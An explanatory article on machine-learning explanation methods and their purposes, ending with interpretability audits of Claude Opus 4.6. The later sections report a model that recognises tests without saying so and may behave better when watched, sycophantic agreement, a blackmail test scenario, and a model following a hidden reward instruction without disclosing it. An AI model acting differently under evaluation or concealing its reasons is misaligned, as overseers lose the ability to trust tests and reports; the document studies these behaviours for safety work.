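# What a good explanation method should do: check a model's behaviour, debug it, and explain it to others without leaking training data

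## What explanation methods do and the purposes they serve

An explanation method produces a human-readable account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or of how the model behaves in general. Published lists of these methods' purposes vary, but three recur: checking that a model's behaviour is acceptable, finding the cause of unexpected behaviour, and telling other people how the model works without exposing its training data.

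A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Developers start with training data, which are past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those outcomes. A simple model may have only two such numbers, but a large one may have billions, and nobody can tell why it refused a loan by looking at them.

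The standard way to judge a model, as Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Interpretability* (2017) describes it, is to train it on perhaps 80% of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not one that depends on a quirk of the whole collection, because the held-out data has the same quirk. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly, but an explanation of one of its decisions showed that the words behind it included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters.

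### The main kinds of explanation

A very small model makes it easier to see what each kind of explanation reports, because anyone can compare the report with the truth. Suppose a lender computes

score = 0.5 × income − 1.0 × missed payments,

with income in tens of thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 1.5. An applicant with an income of 4 and one missed payment scores 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and the lender refuses the loan.

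Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the regions that contributed most. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which finds the scores by experiment. To explain a decision about one text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. The explanation is the weights on a handful of words. LIME works on any classifier because it needs no access to the model's internals. However, the explanation applies only to inputs close to the original, and if the model's behaviour is complicated even there, a weighted sum may not describe it.

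Another widely used form of attribution borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it through a company that wants to pay its employees fairly: take the rise in profit when an employee joins a group of colleagues, and average it over all the groups that employee could join. With features in place of employees, the share of feature $i$ is

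$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have some baseline value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among attributions that add up feature by feature, only this one has three properties they wanted: the shares sum to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, so in practice software estimates the average.

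The baseline is an average applicant with an income of 5 and no missed payments, who scores 2.5. Changing the income to 4 lowers the score to 2.0, and adding the missed payment lowers it to 1.0, so income gets −0.5 and the missed payment gets −1.0. Making the changes in the other order gives the same two numbers, because this model only adds its terms together. For such models, the formula simplifies to each feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average.

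The choice of baseline strongly affects the explanation. Compared with an applicant who has no income and no missed payments, the same person under the same model gets +2.0 for income and −1.0 for the missed payment, so income changes from a reason against the loan to a reason for it. Chen and colleagues construct a similar case with gender. In two models that always give identical predictions, being male contributes 0 in one and −10 in the other, only because the developers coded "male" as 0 in one and as 1 in the other and used zero as the baseline.

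A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. In the lending model, raising income from 4 to 5 brings the score to exactly 1.5 and flips the decision. A clean payment record would also flip it, with a score of 2.0, but the applicant can still change only their income. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. The attribution put twice as much weight on the missed payment as on income, so an applicant who saw only the attribution might easily conclude, wrongly, that a higher income alone would not be enough.

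A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a complex one. To build it, a developer runs many cases through the original, records the outputs, and trains a readable model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce them. The idea goes back at least to TREPAN, a method that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995 for extracting trees from neural networks. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) fitted a tree to a model that predicted diabetes risk. The tree revealed a causal problem, which a physician confirmed.

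A surrogate can misdescribe even the lender's rule. Suppose a tree approves applicants with no missed payments if their income is at least 3, and applicants with any missed payments if their income is at least 5. It matches the lender on everyone with at most one missed payment, but it also approves a person with two missed payments and an income of 6, who scores 1.0 and whom the lender refuses. If few such people apply, the tree will agree with the model almost all the time and still get the rule wrong. A surrogate can also rely on different information from the original. The textbook chapter *Explainability* points out that an imitation of a tool that predicts reoffending might use a defendant's sex when the original never did.

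Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. It usually tries to predict how the output would change if developers removed an example and retrained the model. Retraining a large model once per example is impractical, so researchers use approximations, of which influence functions are the best known. It is not yet clear how well these work on language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that an ordinary keyword-search formula is better at finding the relevant training texts in some comparisons and worse in others. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions more directly on small language models. They trained models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm where the ability came from, and then checked whether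 influence functions identified those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself.

For the lender, training-data attribution would identify the past borrowers whose repayments most influenced the weights of 0.5 and −1.0. A cruder, related method would show the applicant a few similar past borrowers, with their incomes, missed payments and defaults. Both explanations consist of real people's financial records. The attribution scores and the counterfactual do not show any past borrower's record, but they could still reveal something about one.

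Finally, some methods read activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. The lender's formula has none because it goes from input to score in one step. A language model produces long lists of them for every word. Sparse autoencoders rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches a concept a person can name. Newer "verbalization" methods, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) surveys, turn the numbers into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that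 make the rebuilding accurate.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used the method on an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The descriptions can also be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in which the description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Invented claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to catch than invented quotations, so the developers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

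### One finding, three purposes

A medical case shows how the three purposes differ, because one discovery bears on all of them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler weighted-sum model. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived.) Another model was less accurate but consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

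The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided against using them. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell which other patterns like it the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

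Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that people can read as a set of graphs. Each graph shows how one feature, or occasionally a pair, raises or lowers the risk, and the prediction is the sum of these effects. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, and random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, had 0.846. The new model did slightly better, at 0.857, and it had also learned that asthma lowers risk.

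Whether such a model is acceptable depends on its use. An insurer forecasting deaths under ordinary care should want to keep the asthma pattern, since asthma patients who get that care do survive more often. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would deny asthma patients the treatment that made their risk low. Caruana (2022) says in lecture slides that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Accuracy on held-out patients cannot show whether the model is safe for treatment decisions, because the held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care.

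Someone debugging the model needs to know where the rule came from. The records were accurate but incomplete. They described patients by history, examination, blood tests and chest X-ray, and left out the later care that had kept the asthma patients alive. Collecting better data would mean withholding intensive care from people with asthma, which Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, dismisses as unethical. That leaves editing the model, by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Knowing the cause also helps the team look for similar faults. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same mechanism but had not confirmed it. The graph for heart rate exposed a different kind of fault. Its curve had an odd shape, and on inspection the data contained no patient with a recorded rate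 between 40 and 120. Whoever entered the data had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and coded it as zero, along with the rates nobody had measured, which together accounted for 91% of the patients.

Telling a patient "your asthma lowers your risk" would correctly describe the unedited model, but it would be terrible medical advice. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction in lending, where "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". A clinician needs to know that the score forecasts death among patients who receive the usual care, and that it rests on correlations. The hospital can explain this with the asthma graph and a sentence about intensive care, without showing anyone a patient's file. Explaining the score by showing the most similar past patients would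 disclose their medical histories. Graphs are safer, but they too can rest on very few people. For example, the age curve runs to 106, but hardly any of the patients were over 95.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and verification

The asthma finding was useful because the rule really was in the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The asthma rule was faithful but implausible, and its implausibility made people investigate. If the project had instead used a text generator trained on doctors' own written reasons, the generator might well have explained each prediction by the patient's age and temperature. Doctors would have accepted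 those explanations, and the asthma rule would have gone unnoticed.

Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that neither people's approval of explanations nor their performance when using them can measure faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

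Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. They test a surrogate by counting how often it agrees with the original model, and an attribution by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input and checking whether the output changes. Each test depends on its own assumptions, such as the assumption in deletion tests that parts of the input contribute independently. Different tests can give different results on different models and tasks, and measuring faithfulness is still an open problem, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

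An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. For example, the two-rule tree for the lender is completely reliable for applicants with at most one missed payment and unreliable for the rest.

"Verification" also needs care. In computer science it often means a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input. The lender's formula is easy to prove things about in this way. Because the weight on income is positive, a higher income can never lower the score, whatever the other numbers are. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs make the same point about a loan model of this form, and add that such certainty is all but impossible for more complex models. In discussions of explanation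 methods, verification usually means, more loosely, checking that a model's behaviour is acceptable for its intended use. Caruana and colleagues use the word this way when they write that in health care "model verification and debuggability are as important as accuracy". Their asthma graph gave the doctors a specific reason not to let the model send people home, though it was not a proof covering every possible patient.

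## Lists of purposes, and the case for choosing the purpose first

Researchers disagree about what explanations are for. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 publications and found almost none that fully agreed on the goals. This matters because a method that serves one purpose can defeat another. For example, an engineer looking for the cause of a bad loan decision may need to see the records of past borrowers that influenced it, but an applicant should never see them.

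### What the lists contain

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists five reasons researchers gave for wanting models that people can understand: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Trust is the vaguest of these. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, accuracy is enough to justify it and an explanation adds nothing. Lipton suggests that people may also care about which cases a model gets right. They can rely on a model without added risk if it errs only where people also err, but it may always need a supervisor if it fails on cases people find easy.

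Causality is the hope that a model's associations will suggest causes for scientists to test by experiment. Transferability is whether a model still works when conditions change, and using the model can itself change them. For example, borrowers can raise a credit score by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same, without becoming better able to repay. Informativeness means giving the person making a decision more than the model's output alone, for instance by pointing a doctor to similar past cases. Explanations matter for fairness because accuracy figures cannot rule out racial discrimination, and because people who want to contest a decision need reasons specific enough to prove wrong.

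Lipton sees the same problem in all five, which is that training optimises something narrower than what people want. A hiring algorithm should pick productive staff ethically and legally, but developers usually can't optimise for ethics and legality directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) base their account on this idea in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, and they distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain they are about a missile's position, but not the effect of a consideration that nobody included in the problem statement.

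Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which people need an explanation: seeking scientific knowledge, making a complex system safe, guarding against discrimination, optimising a stand-in for the real goal, and trading one goal against another. As an example of a stand-in, a clinical system might optimise cholesterol levels and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. They say nobody needs an explanation when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system so thoroughly that they trust it without one. Their examples of systems that work without explanations are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

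Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a shorter and more practical list: verifying a system, improving it, learning from it and complying with the law. On improvement, they note that two equally accurate models can rely on very different features, so accuracy alone can't show which is more appropriate. Their example of learning from a system is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that an expert commentator said no human would play. They expect that professionals have since adopted such strategies. The textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* also lists discovery, along with improving and justifying models. It describes researchers who predicted almond yields and used explanation methods to see how fertiliser affected the prediction. Discovery is the main purpose on these lists that falls outside checking a model,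 debugging it and explaining it to others.

Privacy is rarely a goal of papers on explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list nine goals and count the papers that pursue each. They found more than 100 papers on informativeness, 50 on transferability, 14 on fairness and only one on privacy awareness, which they call "almost forgotten". They also point out that an explanation can help a developer discover that a model has stored something private, but can also help an outsider extract it.

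Most items on the lists fit one of the three purposes, some of them loosely:

| List | Checking behaviour | Finding faults | Telling others | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | trust, fairness | transferability | informativeness, fairness | absent |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | safety, ethics | mismatched objectives | no separate item | a property to check or trade off |
| Samek and colleagues | verification | improvement | legal compliance | absent |
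| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | trustworthiness, confidence, fairness | transferability | informativeness, accessibility | a goal, with one paper |
| *Goals of Interpretability* | justification to auditors | improvement | justification to people affected | absent |

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from people instead of methods, arguing that explanations mainly exist to satisfy stakeholders' "desiderata", meaning their interests, expectations, needs and demands about a system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, reports that each desideratum has a substantial side and an epistemic side. A lending model that treats men and women alike satisfies the substantial side of fairness, but the epistemic side requires that an applicant or regulator can find out whether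 it does. The other lists commonly confuse the two sides. An explanation can help someone see whether a model is fair, and perhaps then repair it, but it cannot make the model fair by itself.

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists Langer and colleagues' stakeholder classes as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. People whose records trained the model have no class of their own. *Goals of Interpretability* names them, but none of its examples shows what an explanation would do for them.

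ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, an international technical specification published in September 2025, lists separate objectives for users, developers, several kinds of provider, evaluators, auditors, the subjects of AI systems, policy makers and regulators. The introduction to the March 2025 draft makes evaluating a system's trustworthiness the overarching goal and gives examples of narrower ones: developers want to find and fix bugs, users want to know how much to rely on the system, and service providers want to show that they comply with the law. The draft covers privacy in an annex on concerns and limitations, so it treats privacy more as a risk of explaining a model than as a reason to explain it.

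### Persuasion as a goal

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, list five goals for explanations: predicting behaviour, assurance, persuasion, improving performance and debugging.

Prediction means working out what a model will do in a new situation without running it. One test is to let people study the explanations, then ask them, without access to the model, to construct an input that would produce a chosen behaviour. Assurance is the broader purpose of establishing that the model has some general property, such as never acting against human interests. A mathematical proof would be the strongest form, but people may settle for an explanation that suggests the property holds.

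Debugging and improving performance overlap, but they start from different problems. A developer debugs when the model departs from its design or when a hidden assumption fails, such as that all the training data is labelled correctly. A model can also match its design and still perform poorly, and an explanation may then help improve it by suggesting a better design or more balanced data.

Persuasion means convincing someone that a model has a property, whether or not it does. The researchers include it because people have used explanations this way, not because they recommend it. Hardly anyone sets out to build a persuasive picture, but a company that needs an auditor's approval has a reason to prefer explanations that look reassuring, and a researcher with no good test of faithfulness may easily choose a method because its pictures look sensible. Experiments on saliency maps have raised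 the suspicion that some were chosen for this reason.

Lipton gives a similar warning about methods that developers tune to satisfy people's subjective demands. He compares them to admissions officers who attribute decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender. The ISO/IEC draft also lists "excessive persuasion" among its concerns.

Justifying a model to others doesn't have to be persuasion in this sense. In an example from *Goals of Interpretability*, officials receive a forecast of unusually low water supply and check its explanation against what they know before rationing water. If the explanation makes no sense to a hydrologist, the officials can question the forecast. Persuasion becomes a problem when the developer would have shown a reassuring explanation no matter what the model was doing. Biecek and Samek's advice to "explain to question"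 a model is partly a response to this danger.

### Who receives explanations in practice

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so came from about twenty organisations, most of them members of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and described how their organisations had used explanations.

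The data scientists without tools hoped such tools would help them debug models, monitor them after release, justify decisions to customers and pass internal audits. Most of the explanations that organisations had deployed served the engineers who built the models. Of the eight deployments Bhatt and colleagues summarise, five gave explanations to engineers, three gave them to specialists such as loan officers and content moderators, and none gave them to the people the model made decisions about.

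Some of the obstacles were technical. One organisation wanted to show drivers which past drivers had most influenced the price of their car insurance. The calculations were too slow to offer to customers, and when they did finish, many of the results were outliers, drivers so unusual that they influenced everybody's price. Other explanations contradicted what experts knew, partly because the models had learned spurious correlations, so some organisations had experts review explanations before users saw them. Three organisations also mentioned privacy, because some explanations can reveal information about the training data.

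The engineers often used explanations as a sanity check before release, which combines verification with debugging. They asked whether the features behind a decision made sense, and that depends on what the model is for. One organisation that analysed videos of drivers' faces trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Because people often raise their cheeks when they smile, both models used the mouth. The organisation accepted this in the smile detector but regarded it as a fault in the cheek detector.

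The study has limits. Around half of the people in the second group were research scientists or engineers, who would know most about engineers' uses. The interviews also took place before chatbots built on language models became common, so they are weak evidence of how often organisations explain models to the public today. Still, members of a body devoted to good AI practice should have been more likely than most to give the public explanations, and few of them did.

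Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no good way to decide why they wanted an explanation. One research scientist said senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and in some organisations it had become a formality. Bhatt and colleagues advise organisations to identify who will receive the explanation, ask those people what they need to understand, trust or contest the model, and establish how they will use the explanation. A one-off check needs a different kind of explanation from a process in which people's feedback is used to change the model.

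### Explanations as diagnostic tests

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, think purposes such as "debugging" and "trust" are still too broad. They argue that researchers should test each explanation method for a defined use before anyone relies on it. They compare these methods to medical diagnostics. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's health in general.

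One example is a model that detects objects in photographs. Its developer worries that it reports a tennis racket whenever it detects a person, because people and rackets often appear together. The purpose "debug the model" then becomes "find out whether the model relies on one object to detect another that usually appears with it". The reverse problem, where the model relies on two objects seldom appearing together, counts as a separate use. It is harder to detect because few photographs contain both objects.

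With a use this narrow, the developer can test the explanations properly. They train some models on photographs in which people and rackets nearly always appear together, train others on photographs without that pattern, and confirm which models learned to rely on it. Then they give data scientists the explanations and count how often they identify the faulty models. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard tests with real users doing a real task as the most direct evidence that an explanation works. Simplified tasks with ordinary volunteers are cheaper, and formulas that score explanations without any people are cheaper still, but someone has to show that their results hold for the real task. Developers should also compare explanations with simpler tools. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people making decisions with AI in which showing the model's confidence did about as well as dedicated explanation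 methods.

A defined use also guards against mistaking one kind of explanation for another. For the lender's refused applicant, the attribution method gave income a share of −0.5 because the applicant earned less than average. Someone who mistook that share for the model's weight on income, which is +0.5, would conclude that earning more lowers the score. The attribution is perfectly faithful, but it describes how this applicant differs from the average one, and the reader wanted to know what would happen if the applicant earned more.

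### The case for general understanding

The main objection to choosing the purpose first is that the same understanding can serve several purposes. The asthma graph in the pneumonia model helped people judge the model, repair it and describe it. A team that had tested its explanations only for, say, data-entry errors might never have looked at asthma.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's theory strengthens the objection. If people need explanations because they can't list everything that matters, then requiring them to name the fault in advance defeats much of the purpose. Nobody set out to put gender bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and people noticed the pattern only afterwards. Scientific discovery is even harder to define in advance, since a researcher can't say what the new knowledge will look like.

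Some alignment researchers who value general understanding accept that it also needs testing. They point to the Activation Atlas, a visual map of what an image-recognition network has learned. The atlas was not a tool for one narrow task, but people who studied it could fool the network into particular mistakes by overlaying ordinary photographs, which is good evidence that they had learned something true about the network. If an explanation makes people feel they understand a model but doesn't help them do anything new, there is little reason to trust that feeling.

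This narrows the disagreement considerably. Developers should explore a model without a particular fault in mind, because there are some faults nobody would think to test for. But when someone claims that a method catches faults or shows that a model is safe, other people need evidence for that specific claim, and they can only collect it for a defined use. The racket test shows whether a method finds one kind of fault, but it can't establish that a model has no others.

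Choosing a purpose also requires knowing what the methods can do. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys of the field in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and they agree that analysing the intended use is essential. However, they argue that people can't set the right requirements without knowing the methods' properties thoroughly, such as whether a method needs access to the model's internals and whether it explains one decision or the whole model. For example, an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can't use a method that reads activations, even if it suits the purpose well. Developers will probably have to move back and forth between choosing a purpose and studying the methods.

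To test its explanations, the lender needs a more specific purpose than "explain refusals", such as "tell refused applicants what they could change to get the loan, without revealing whether any particular person is in the training data". Developers can then check whether applicants who make the change get approved, and attack their own explanations to see whether they reveal who is in the training data.

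## The case for using explanations to check whether a model is acceptable

Explanations could help developers check a model because some problems are very hard to find by testing alone.

Tests cover only a sample of the inputs a model will receive. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 requests. A test of 1,000 typical requests has about a 1% chance of catching this, but if the chatbot gets a million requests a day after release, it will give around ten dangerous answers daily. Testers can look for inputs likely to cause trouble, but they have to guess what those are. An explanation can reveal a problem that no test input has triggered. For example, the lender's formula shows that someone with ten missed payments would get a loan if they earned 230,000, even if nobody like that has ever applied.

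A model can also be accurate for unacceptable reasons, as the pneumonia models were. With language models, the same wrong answer can have a minor cause or a serious one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the example of a model that confirms a user's false claim. The model may be confused, or it may have recognised the error and agreed anyway to please the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Teaching the model more facts might fix the confusion, but it wouldn't fix the sycophancy.

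Finally, a capable model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to passages from Anthropic's assessment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, it became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful standing instructions, though most other results changed little. The model may behave well partly because it suspects that someone is checking. Anthropic also suggests a more innocent explanation, that the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, and may do the same in real use. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, couldn't reach a formal assessment in the time it had because the model mentioned being tested so often.

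If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, something inside it must distinguish the two, and a method that reads activations might detect it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists several such methods among its safety assessment tools.

### The steps of a check

Using explanations to check a model takes four steps. The developer states what behaviour would be unacceptable, works out what an explanation should show if the model behaved that way and if it didn't, looks for those signs, and confirms any finding by changing the input or the model.

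The chatbot that confirms false claims is unacceptable if it recognises the error and agrees anyway. In that case, an explanation of its internal state just before the answer should show the correct fact or something about pleasing the user. If the model is only confused, the explanation should show neither. A developer who finds the correct fact can then delete the user's opinion from the prompt and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, the opinion caused the error.

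In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) confirmed many explanations by changing the input. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was shown a short piece of code that returns a random number from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI investigator suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the names were changed to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

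Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a well-known case in which researchers tested an explanation by changing a model's internal features. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal features suggested that a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put a "California" feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best available standard, because the explanation made a prediction that the model's behaviour could have refuted. However, the test took a great deal of human work for a single prompt, and a commercial model answers a vast number every day.

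### How natural language autoencoders work

Natural language autoencoders, the method that helped explain Claude's replies in Russian, are an attempt to explain activations with much less work. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Here the input is an activation and the compressed version is English text. The hope is that if the network can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must contain much of the same information.

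Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with a frozen copy of the model they want to study, called the target, and choose one of its layers, usually about two-thirds of the way through. At each token (a word or piece of a word), that layer produces an activation $h_l$. A second copy of the model, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed instruction to describe an activation, with $h_l$ inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description made up of four or five short snippets. A third copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the chosen one and estimates $h_l$ from this description alone.

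Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h_l}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h_l)}\left[\lVert h_l - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer, $AR$ is the reconstructor and $z$ is the description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a smaller error more likely.

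The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_l - \bar{h}_l\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}_l$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions failed to recover between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation.

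This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model would probably be "thinking" at the end of each one. Both copies were trained on these summaries before the main training, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's wording close to that starting style. The researchers also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the summaries may have introduced a bias, because they are one model's guesses about another.

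The method also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens of text to read one activation, so auditors have to choose which parts to read when a transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Auditors can also use the reconstructor to intervene on the target model. They edit a description, turn both versions back into activations, and take the difference, $\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$. Adding a scaled copy of $\Delta$ to the target's activation pushes the model towards the edited description. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model also had a hidden instruction that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the resulting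 difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests that information about the reward had influenced its choice. However, small changes to the prompt could remove the original behaviour.

### Unspoken suspicion in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used the autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, testers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on its own result, and a separate method for tracing internal features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

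The audit also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, and testers check whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

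To measure this across many tests, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and had another model grade the descriptions at those tokens. They counted a transcript as suspicious if any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would still mark about 5% of transcripts as suspicious. Anthropic reports that the measure flagged less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. In the destructive coding test, the model never mentioned any suspicion.

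Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect such a belief and checked whether their measure followed:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 real coding sessions it flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests.
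- They compared a prompt that announced a test with a similar one that didn't, and added the difference between the resulting activations to the model. This raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting the difference lowered it.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

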